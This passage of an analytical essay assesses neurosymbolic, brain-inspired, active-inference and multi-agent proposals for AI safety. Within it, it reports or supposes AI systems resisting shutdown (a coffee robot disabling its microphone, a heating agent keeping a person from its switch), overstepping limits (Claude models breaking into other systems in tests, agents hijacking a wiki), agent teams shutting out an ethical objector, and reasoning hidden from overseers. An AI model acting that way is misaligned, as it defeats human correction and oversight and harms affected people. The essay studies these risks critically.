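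Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to manage with far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. For each concept, they average the points of a few labelled examples to get a prototype, and the network classifies a new image by which prototype is nearest. Unlabelled images then have to satisfy the rules and also resemble the labelled ones. On a task with pairs of digits, with one labelled image per digit, the concept score of a standard system, DeepProbLog, went up from 4% to 96%. (The score, known as F1, penalises both misses and false alarms.)

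On real driving images, with 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16 out of 1, a gain smaller than the reported spread around each figure. A second measure, of how much the network merges different concepts, clearly improved, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. The low scores may partly reflect how hard the concepts are to see in street scenes, rather than shortcuts alone. Whatever the cause, nobody should trust an explanation or a proof that rests on concepts with a score of 0.16.

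Prototypes also depend on labelled examples of every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia left two concepts without any, and the score fell from 0.94 to 0.42. This is worrying for a safety system, because an unusual danger may well be the concept that has no examples.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that checks, before training, whether a set of rules allows only one reading of the concepts. For example, if a system must name four different digits from 0 to 3, and the only other rules are that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two add up to 3, eight readings fit. The program can list them and then add constraints until only the intended one is left. The check is exact, but the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every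 case, so the check could be too slow for a long list of concepts. It also requires the rules and concepts to be explicit and finite.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each output of the network to a single logical statement, so that the network can't satisfy a rule by giving partial weight to several readings. They report far fewer shortcuts on digit tasks. In their worked example, however, the rule for a total of 5 requires the network to read the first digit as 2 and the second as 3, which is close to giving it the concept labels.

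Developers can also leave the shortcuts in place and try to detect them. One method trains five to ten networks and pushes them to interpret the concepts differently. Where the networks agree, the concept is probably sound. If one network confuses pedestrians with red lights and another does the reverse, their disagreement is a reason not to trust either concept, and developers can use it to find where labels would help most. Training this many networks takes several times as much computation as training one, and someone still has to decide what the car should do when they disagree.

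The 2026 survey compares ten remedies. Researchers have tried four of them on the real driving data (concept labels, prototypes, a form of weak supervision, and a penalty for using too few concepts), and none prevented all the shortcuts. The other six have not been tested on that data. Marconato and colleagues see some promise in taking the concepts from large pretrained models, which have already had to distinguish many objects, but they cite evidence that such models can miss even basic visual concepts. If this works, the safety of the neurosymbolic system will depend partly on a network built with the current approach.

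Systems that learn both their concepts and their rules, as Garcez's cycle might require, can go wrong in even more ways. They can pair a wrong concept with a wrong rule and still get the answer right, and labelling the concepts doesn't necessarily correct the rule.

So readable rules can make a system safer when the concepts are few and people can check them directly. The dose-checking program from the previous section is a good candidate because it receives the drug and the dose as typed entries, which no network has to interpret. For a car or a general assistant, developers would have to show that the concepts are accurate on test data they couldn't see while building the system, and that they stay accurate when the rules change.

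### Mathematics as a natural experiment

We can study the symbolic half of the design in mathematics, where the problem of concepts mostly doesn't arise. In a formal language such as Lean, every symbol has an exact definition, and a program can check each step of a proof. Different kinds of system have also produced several results in mathematics over the last three years.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the leading contest for school students, scoring 28 points out of 42. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests ideas and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. AlphaProof uses a language model to guide a search for proofs in Lean. Marcus called the work a "powerful proof of concept" for neurosymbolic AI,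 but considered it a kind of cheat that people had first translated the problems into formal language.

A year later, Google DeepMind's entry no longer needed problems translated into the specialist formal languages that its 2024 systems had relied on (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* quotes the company's head, Demis Hassabis, saying the model worked "end-to-end in natural language", from the official problem descriptions to the finished proofs, within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. OpenAI's model got the same score, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that the two had solved the same five problems.

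In 2026 the two lines of work came together. General models now find proofs of major open problems, and Lean checks them. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. The same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient approximation, also with a Lean version.

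Critics of the neurosymbolic thesis can cite the 2025 result as evidence. In July 2024, Marcus wrote that the current approach had reached a plateau and that language models don't reason through problems. Within a year, models working in ordinary language had beaten the hybrid systems he admired on new problems that required long chains of reasoning. This also fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods with human knowledge built in.

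The problems were different and the 2025 models had an extra year of progress behind them, so we can't infer from this comparison how a hybrid with the same underlying model would have done. But the 2025 result does refute the claim that language models can't do this kind of work without a symbolic component.

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems can claim credit for the proof checking. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the paper that described AlphaProof, says that the reasoning of language models has been difficult to verify. Human judges could grade six olympiad answers, but a long proof of a famous conjecture could take specialists months to check. Lean can confirm such a proof without anyone having to trust the model that found it. In 2024, Marcus recommended using symbolic software to vet a language model's output, and the practice has spread to the most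 important results in the field.

I think that counts against his claim about ability and supports his claim about trust. Only the second claim matters for safety, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case for it. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement is the conjecture they had in mind. They can usually do this by reading it, because they share exact definitions. No one has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, or "harm" in terms of an agent's actions, precisely enough for a program to check a car or an assistant the way Lean checks a proof.

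### What counts as neurosymbolic

Marcus has since said that more parts of the current approach vindicate his thesis. His examples include code interpreters, which let a language model write a program and run it to get an answer, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which combines a language model with a lot of ordinary software. Critics say the thesis has weakened so much that it's hard to see what would count against it.

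He has a reasonable defence. His 2024 essay already proposed using language models as components in larger systems, and a model that uses a program for arithmetic fits that description. He was also arguing against prominent researchers who had dismissed the idea of combining networks with symbols, and they were wrong if they meant that such combinations would never be useful.

But the essay also said that there could be "no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). If any model that can run code is neurosymbolic, this claim is nearly impossible to refute, because every leading company gives its models that ability. Garcez also broadens the term by describing two other techniques as steps towards neurosymbolic AI: distillation, which trains a smaller network on what a larger one has learned, and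 extra computing at the time of answering. He adds, however, that distillation has limited value without an explicit symbolic description.

A broad definition of neurosymbolic AI especially weakens the claim that it is safer. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests were also language models working through ordinary software. If supporters count Claude Code as a success for neurosymbolic AI, they should presumably count those incidents among its failures, and the label no longer separates a safer kind of system from the current one.

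The remedy is to settle what a claim means before looking at the results. The claim should specify the symbolic part and what it does, the system to compare it with, and a result that would count against the claim. Judged this way, four claims that share a name have very different track records.

| Claim | What would count against it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't solve hard, unfamiliar reasoning problems without a symbolic part | A model that solves them in ordinary language | Refuted at the 2025 olympiad |
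| A symbolic checker makes a network's results easier to trust | Checked results turn out wrong as often as unchecked ones | Well supported in mathematics |
| Written rules make a network learn the concepts they name | Right answers with wrong concepts | False in general: 11 of 20 runs on exclusive-or |
| Readable rules make a general AI safer than a rival of equal ability | Equal or greater harm in a fair comparison | No such comparison in the work above |

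Most outsider proposals make the fourth claim but tend to support it with evidence for the second. Researchers could provide better evidence for the fourth claim with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what it contributed. For a self-driving car, they could train the same network with and without the logical layer, add the emergency rule to both (by editing a line in one and retraining the other), and count how often each drives on when there is a person in the road. They should write down beforehand what difference they expect and what result would make them give up the claim.

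## Brain-inspired systems: does likeness to the brain explain the result, or make it safe?

People who propose brain-inspired AI often claim that a feature copied from the brain makes their system both perform well and safe. Researchers can test the claim about performance with ablations, which remove or change the feature and measure the effect. They have run many on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that became famous in 2025, and found that its hierarchy explains little of its best-known result. The claim about safety has been tested much less and rests mostly on arguments about where a machine's goals would come from.

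### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Some parts of the brain change quickly and handle immediate detail, while others change slowly and handle more abstract matters. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) copied this arrangement in a network with a slow module for planning and a fast one for detailed work. The project, based mainly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, did not try to simulate a whole brain, which the Human Brain Project had hoped to do. Both modules are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

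Each module keeps a state, a set of numbers that it revises as it works on a puzzle $x$. The fast module revises its state several times, and then the slow module revises its own state once:

$z_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow f_{\text{fast}}(z_{\text{fast}}, z_{\text{slow}}, x)$

$z_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow f_{\text{slow}}(z_{\text{slow}}, z_{\text{fast}})$

The published version makes two fast updates for each slow one and runs this cycle twice before producing an answer from the slow state. An outer loop repeats this up to 16 times. Each round starts from the previous round's final states, so the model can refine its answer, and a learned signal indicates when to stop. Training compares the answer after every round with the correct one and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, so HRM only partly departs from the current approach.

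HRM's headline result was a score of about 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a transformation, and the solver has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, had scored 34.5%. HRM had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 tasks, with no ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a likeness to the brain that they hadn't built in. They measured how many independent directions the activity of each module used, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

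$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If the activity spreads evenly over 30 directions, the ratio is 30. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 in the slow module and 30 in the fast one, while an untrained copy had about 41 and 42. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is also larger in higher areas than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. Wang and colleagues call this evidence "correlational", since they didn't show that the difference between the modules helps the model solve anything.

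### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on tasks that weren't public. Its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize didn't regard the 2% as meaningful progress. The drop on ARC-AGI-1, from 41% on public tasks to 32%, was on the high side of normal. But if the model had merely fitted itself to the public tasks, its score could have fallen to 10% or less, so the result was real and, for such a small model, impressive.

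ARC Prize first replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the process unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, and with a single round of the outer loop the two scored the same. The remaining gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. ARC Prize also found that updating the slow and fast modules either more or fewer times lowered the score.

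The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. The learned stopping signal mattered less, since using it gave scores within a few points of running all 16 rounds.

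HRM's makers trained it on worked examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 they then tested it on, but not on the test answers. In another ablation, ARC Prize trained it on the examples from those 400 tasks alone, and it still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from practice on the test tasks, and fairly little carried over from other puzzles.

This practice is essential to the design. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number, but not the worked examples. It must already have learned what transformation the number stands for, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training, whereas a language model can read the examples in its prompt. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted about 449 million parameters in the table that stores these numbers, none of which are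 included in the advertised 27 million.

The last ablation varied the number of altered copies of each puzzle used in training. HRM's developers had rotated, flipped and recoloured each puzzle to produce up to 1,000 versions. ARC Prize found that 300 worked nearly as well, and that with only 30, performance was within 4% of the best. HRM also answers many versions of each test puzzle and chooses its final answer by vote, but reducing the number of votes hurt performance less than reducing the number of training copies.

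In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed HRM's slow module and doubled the layers in its fast one. The resulting model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and a run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. HRM's training corrects only the last step of each round, which its makers considered more plausible for a brain than tracing an error back through every step. But Ge and colleagues point out that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, train in much the same way. This training method therefore doesn't show that HRM is especially like a brain.

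### What later work changed

Other researchers soon simplified HRM further and got better results. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two modules with one small network and drops the biological motivation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also builds on the idea that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from the hierarchy.

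These models differ in many ways at once, so Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained them under more uniform conditions. With the number of parameters held equal, separate slow and fast modules did slightly better than one shared module on Sudoku but worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Recurrence helped much more on Sudoku and mazes than on ARC-AGI-1, the task that made HRM famous. A network without recurrence solved 18% of the hard Sudoku puzzles and 8% of the mazes, while HRM solved 50% and 71%. On ARC-AGI-1, the network without recurrence scored 33.5% and HRM scored 40.3%.

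The hierarchy may still help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau cut the Tiny Recursive Model's two states down to one, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) beat the original on Sudoku by 3.8 points with a single state, by making some parts of it change slowly and reading the answer only from those parts. They argue that this delay makes the network less likely to memorise its training puzzles. If they are right, a mixture of speeds does help, but for a reason unrelated to planning.

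The case for two speeds is stronger in language modeling. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compares two networks of about 1.2 billion parameters that reuse their layers. The version with fast and slow modules reached a loss of about 4.2, while the version with one speed got stuck at 7.6. But an ordinary transformer also reached about 4.2, so the second speed only helped the layer-reusing network match the standard design.

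In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model for about $1,500 and found it competitive with open models that had used 96 to 432 times as much computing. That comparison mixes the effects of the design and the training data, because the model learned only from questions paired with answers rather than from general text. A better comparison in the same paper adds one change at a time while holding the amount of computing equal. The scores are percentages on a test of general knowledge (MMLU) and two tests of mathematics.

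| Design and training | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that learns to predict questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer that learns to predict only the answers | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| The same, with every word of the question visible to every other | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM trained in the same way as the row above | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The changes in training added about 13 points on MMLU, and switching to HRM added nearly 8 more. With the ordinary training used in the first row, HRM's advantage was only 3 points. The brain-inspired design may therefore be good for small language models, but it accounts for less than half of the gain, and the evidence comes from the company that invented it.

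Wang, Li and colleagues list recurrence among the principles they took from neuroscience, so a defender of HRM could call it brain-like. But the Universal Transformer, an older design, already had both a refinement loop and a learned stopping signal. Engineers can take a good idea from the brain even if its likeness to the brain isn't why it works. The HRM finding that held up in the ablations is that a small network can solve hard puzzles if it practises refining its own answers.

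### Reasoning that nobody can read

HRM's design also has a drawback for safety. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The text may leave out what decided the answer, but overseers can search it for signs of a bad plan. HRM reasons in its hidden states and writes only the answer. Its makers present this as an advantage and call written reasoning "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". For *HRM-Text*, they removed long written reasoning from the training data so that the model would rely on internal computation.

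Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, say that this takes away the model's "most accessible audit trail". They tried to recover one from the hidden states. Simple classifiers could read many facts from the states with about 90% accuracy, such as whether a Sudoku row contained a repeated digit. But removing the directions that carried those facts harmed the model's answers no more than removing random directions, so the test gave no evidence that the model was using them. They then tried sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler features. Removing the 50 highest-ranked features did no more damage than removing 50 random ones.

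The names "planner" and "worker" don't reliably describe what the two parts do. On Sudoku, the developing solution was mostly in the slow "planner" state, as the design intends, but on mazes it was mostly in the fast "worker" state. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state partway through a maze with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the end. The neurosymbolic car's labels were unreliable in the same way, since it classified pedestrians as "red light".

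HRM's developers extracted its draft answers at each step, and on Sudoku these looked to them like a methodical search with backtracking. But when Ren and Liu (2026) followed individual puzzles in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, the error usually stayed flat for many rounds and then dropped to zero in one, as if the model had been guessing until a guess worked. HRM could also fail on a Sudoku with one empty square, because it had trained only on very hard puzzles and had never learned to leave a nearly finished grid alone. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this. Combined with two ways of making the model guess more often, it also raised the score on hard puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

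None of this makes a Sudoku solver dangerous. If developers built a general agent this way, however, an investigator could see what it had done but would have no written record of why. Anyone who proposes such a design as safer needs to offer a substitute for that record.

### A robustness claim that depended on a faulty test

In 2017, Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli claimed a safety benefit that others could measure. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Inspired by how the branches of nerve cells respond to signals, they trained networks whose units mostly had outputs near the top or bottom of their range. Standard attacks on these networks largely failed.

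Those attacks calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's error. A unit at the end of its range barely responds to slight changes, so the calculated effects became tiny, and the computer's limited precision made them useless. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge corrected the calculation later that year, and the attacks succeeded again. The original test had measured a weakness in the attack, so its results were little evidence of whether the network was robust. Likeness to the brain made this mistake easier to miss, because brains do cope well with small changes to an image and so the result seemed plausible.

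### Intelligence without drives

Many arguments for the safety of brain-like AI concern goals, which are harder to test than robustness. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later the neuroscience company Numenta, makes one of the best known in his book *A Thousand Brains*. He separates the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, from the older parts beneath it. In his view, the neocortex uses much the same learning procedure everywhere to build a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which people can use to go anywhere but which has no goals of its own. He attributes hunger, fear and ambition to the older parts. He therefore argues that engineers who copied only the neocortex would get intelligence without dangerous drives, and that a machine would resist its owners or copy itself only if somebody deliberately designed it to.

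Many neuroscientists dislike this division. Birds manage sophisticated behaviour with a differently arranged brain, and the neocortex depends on older structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks a corrected version holds up. In his version, a large part of the brain, including the neocortex and several older structures, learns from scratch, while another part, including the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supplies innate reactions.

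Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that intelligence and goals can be separated, but objects that a useful agent must get its goals from somewhere. Hawkins himself imagines robots that build a settlement on Mars, and says that nobody would want them to lie around in the sun all day. Some part of the robot has to do the job of the older brain and judge the plans that the artificial neocortex proposes. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to use for that part.

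If the judge understood the world as well as the neocortex does, it would need goals of its own, and the same problem would arise again. Suppose instead that the judge is a fairly simple program for a robot on Mars. The robot needs oxygen, so it needs a working oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. The judge has to mark the robot's ideas about finding a lubricant as good, even though it has no concept of a lubricant. It can learn to do this by association, marking as good whatever seems to lead to something it has already marked as good.

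This arrangement can fail on outer alignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company under the rule that a higher share price is good, and eventually finds that it can hack the stock exchange. The arrangement can also fail on inner alignment, if the associations drift away from the rule. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who got his motives from his older brain but whose book encourages people to thwart the older brain.

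An agent can resist its owners even without a built-in urge to survive. Byrnes borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot predicts that its owner is about to ask for tea instead, it also predicts that hearing the request will stop the coffee from arriving, so a plan to switch off its microphone scores better. A more careful goal, such as doing what the owner currently wants, would avoid this, but someone still has to install it accurately.

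Hawkins could reply that engineers should build only the map, a system that answers questions and has no goals. Byrnes was once attracted to this idea but came to doubt that such a system would be capable enough, because people seem to rely on reward even to decide which thoughts are worth pursuing. He also expected the public to insist on machines that do things, and that prediction has held up well. A network that only predicts text is fairly close to a map, and developers turn it into an agent because customers pay for agents.

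Some proposals would instead give machines human drives on purpose, especially social ones such as sympathy. Byrnes takes this seriously as a research direction. It might produce a machine whose moral intuitions resemble ours even in strange situations, but nobody yet understands human social instincts well enough to code them. Hawkins's argument answers the fear that any intelligent machine will crave power because people do, but it doesn't address the danger from goals that people deliberately give a machine.

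### Active inference and VERSES

The company VERSES AI, with the neuroscientist Karl Friston as its chief scientist, promoted a design that has goals from the start. It rests on active inference, a theory that Friston developed to explain how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent has a model $p$ of how hidden states of the world, $s$, produce its observations, $o$. It also has beliefs $q(s)$ about which state the world is in, and it tries to keep a quantity called free energy low:

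$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$

The first term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the best ones its model allows, and the agent reduces it by perceiving more accurately. The second term is surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. The agent can reduce surprise by acting to bring about observations it expects. Designers give the agent a goal by making it "expect" what they want to happen. When planning, the agent also values actions that would reduce its uncertainty, so it has a reason to explore.

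Supporters say that such an agent is safer because it seeks equilibrium with its surroundings, whereas a system that maximises a reward always seeks more. The argument has some merit, because an agent that expects a room to be at 20 degrees has no reason to heat it to 200. A target that an agent can reach is less alarming than one with no upper limit, such as raising a share price.

But keeping an equilibrium also means resisting whatever disturbs it. Suppose a heating agent gives a warm room a probability of 0.99 and a cold one 0.01. Its surprise is then $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ for a warm room and $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ for a cold one. If it predicts that someone is about to switch it off and that the room will then get cold, it will also predict much less surprise from a plan that keeps the person away from the switch. Ordinary thermostats don't do this because they have no model of people.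 The designers could also make the agent expect to obey its owner, but they would have to specify obedience correctly, which is Byrnes's problem again.

In December 2023, VERSES published an open letter to OpenAI, announcing a breakthrough in active inference and asking for assistance under OpenAI's charter. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical condition for this help is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so VERSES was making a very large claim, and outsiders had little evidence to judge it by.

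VERSES took a sensible step in February 2024 when it named three public benchmarks that it hadn't designed and could fail, and set a target date for each. One covered classifying and generating images. Another was Atari 100k, a standard test that limits how much an agent may practise each video game. The third was a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The work that followed was more modest. Later in 2024, in *From Pixels to Planning*, Friston and colleagues applied a new kind of active inference model to images, short films, music and simple Atari-style games. In 2025 the company presented AXIOM, an agent that learns without gradient descent and so departs much further from the current approach than HRM does. AXIOM divides the screen into objects, learns simple rules for how they move and collide, and adds to its model when something new appears. It learned most of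 the test games at least as well as two strong deep learning systems, within 10,000 steps of play and with far fewer parameters.

VERSES tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, ten games that the company made itself, in which simple coloured objects move in fairly regular ways. AXIOM starts with the assumption that the world consists of such objects. The result is good evidence that the right assumptions speed up learning, but it doesn't show how AXIOM would do on the Atari games that VERSES originally chose, or anywhere that objects are hard to pick out. An ablation could show how much of AXIOM's success comes from active inference and how much from the assumptions about objects, which an engineer could build into a different kind of agent.

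Early in 2026 VERSES cut its workforce by half, and its founders left. That doesn't settle whether active inference is sound, because companies with sound ideas can still run out of money for many reasons, including bad timing. Commercial success wouldn't have shown that VERSES's agents were safe either. The two years in OpenAI's charter are more informative. They ended in December 2025 without VERSES having come close to general intelligence, which counts heavily against the judgement behind the letter. It counts less against AXIOM as a method for learning simple games, and hardly at all against active inference as a theory of the brain.

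Researchers haven't really tested the claim that such agents are safer because they seek equilibrium. They could give an active inference agent and a reward-maximising agent of similar ability the same task, let both learn that a person sometimes interrupts the task, and count how often each tries to prevent the interruption. Gameworld 10k measured how quickly an agent learned to score points, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether the claim is true.

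## Collective intelligence: are many agents safer than one?

Companies, courts and parliaments work reasonably well even though their members can't read each other's minds. People can see what their colleagues do, rules limit what anyone may do alone, and power depends on the consent of many others. Collective intelligence proposals would make AI safe in a similar way, by using a group of agents whose messages are visible, who check one another, and whose values come from many people instead of one company.

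### Who is in the group

Craig Kaplan worked on AI with the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon in the 1980s and now runs the iQ Company. In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) proposes a network of people and AI agents. Developers would make the agents by customising existing language models. Each agent may be a black box, but the agents solve problems together through a shared symbolic architecture, with explicit rules and a record that people can audit. Everyone who takes part has a vote on the system's ethics. In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague*, he adds that each person would give an agent their own values, and that agents would watch one another once the network runs too fast for people to follow. He says the network will start out aligned with human values and that the design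 includes ways to correct it later, but he doesn't promise that its values will never change.

Louis Rosenberg, who founded Unanimous AI in 2014, wants people to do the thinking. He writes in VentureBeat that conversation works best among four to seven people, so his system splits a large crowd into groups of about that size. A language model in each group sums up the discussion and repeats the main points in a neighbouring group, speaking as if it were a member. Ideas can then spread through thousands of people, though nobody has to listen to more than a few. Rosenberg calls the goal "collective superintelligence" and expects it to have human values because every part of it includes humans.

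*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a collection of services. Its main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but it only has to produce a text, so it has no use for long-term plans. Other services would design, test and update new services. Together, the services could eventually cover every task, including AI research, without any single agent pursuing its own goals in the wider world.

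Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, pursues what it calls "organic alignment", modeled on how cells in a body cooperate without orders from a master cell. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) describes Softmax as a research company that builds tools for training many agents together by reinforcement learning and has no near-term business model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), Shear debates whether advanced AIs might be better understood as beings with their own values than as tools to control.

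*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that general AI might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that delegate work to one another. For example, to write a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, and another analyse them. The paper proposes putting such agents in a controlled market. Each agent would have a verified legal owner and leave a deposit that it would lose if it misbehaved. Tamper-proof logs would record transactions, and automatic brakes would slow or stop the market if activity suddenly surged. The researchers argue that this may be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because overseers would regulate visible dealings between agents instead of the hidden workings of a single system.

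### Safe members and unsafe groups

Suppose a hospital has one agent that treats pain and another that treats fever. Both prescribe paracetamol, and neither exceeds the safe dose for any patient, but a patient with both pain and fever gets a double dose. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of agents, some pairs of agents are individually safe on every input but form an unsafe system. The proof doesn't establish how common such pairs are, but it does mean that nobody can infer that a group is safe merely from the safety of its members.

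The best experimental evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers. They gave the same model 12 tasks, either as a single agent or as a team with different roles. In ten of the tasks, the model worked as a consultancy on problems that real companies had solved illegally. In one, it advised a regional bank on how to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were programming tasks, one of which was to write a policy for treating sepsis when each patient treated raised the cost.

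The teams met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published rules for Claude less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals got a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. A language model did the scoring, and human ratings of 74 proposals showed the same difference.

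Transcripts suggested two causes. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits that applied to all of it, and agents that objected had little effect. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple review steps didn't close the gap.

Kaplan could fairly reply that these teams had no rule letting an objector stop the work, and that his network could have one. Shen and colleagues claim only that alignment doesn't carry over to groups by default. They also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how teams behave in ordinary work. But anyone who proposes checks and balances now has to show that the checks work, since a team of models that had all learned the same ethical rules didn't develop such checks on its own.

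Agents have also caused harm together outside the laboratory. *Worse Together* (2026) cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and another in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki, and notes that the agents misbehaved even though they shared a goal. The paper's own experiments showed that groups could do worse when each user had a separate agent. This is a problem for Kaplan's proposal, which would give every person one.

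A group might even come to act like a single agent with goals that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) calls such a group a "super-agent". Drexler thinks one common argument that this will happen is circular, because a loose collection of services has no goals and so has no motive to turn itself into something that does. However, a super-agent could form without any motive if competition favours groups of services that happen to work together towards growth or profit. Drexler himself says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

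Tomašev and colleagues say that every agent must be aligned individually before it enters the market, and must also be robust against attack and easy to interrupt. The market is an extra layer of protection. This makes the proposal more credible, but it leaves the original alignment problem in place.

### What readable messages leave out

Kaplan compares his agents to citizens. Nobody knows what goes on in a neighbour's brain, but people can live together safely because they can see and regulate what others do. He argues that the network can likewise be transparent even though its members aren't.

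The comparison with human societies has some merit. Most harm requires some action, and a complete record would let investigators trace it. Limits on what each agent may access can also prevent damage, even if no one knows what the agent intends. But societies also depend on the fact that one citizen can rarely do much damage before others notice, that most people share a revulsion against killing, and that criminals fear prison. Designers can't assume any of this about AI agents that work much faster than people.

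A record is also useful only if the people or programs reading it notice the harm. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins, yet it missed one break-in for months. In a network of agents, the harm may not be visible in any single message. For example, a manager agent might ask for the cheapest treatment policy, a programmer agent might write it, and a reviewer agent might confirm that the code runs. Each message looks like ordinary work, and none shows that the policy leaves out some patients.

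Agents can also send false messages without plotting to deceive anyone. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied pairs of language model agents that each had part of the information about a problem. The pairs did worse than a single agent could, and their failures began with agents stating facts that neither had been given. These statements would look clear in a log, but an auditor would have to check them against both agents' information to learn that they were invented.

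Kaplan's best prospect here may be research that makes the member agents more open about what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to behave differently, then trained a small add-on that made the copies state what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models that had acquired their behaviours in very different ways. If such methods become reliable, agents could report what they have learned before they join a network. But the need for special training suggests that a model's ordinary messages are a poor guide to what it has learned.

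### Votes and shared mistakes

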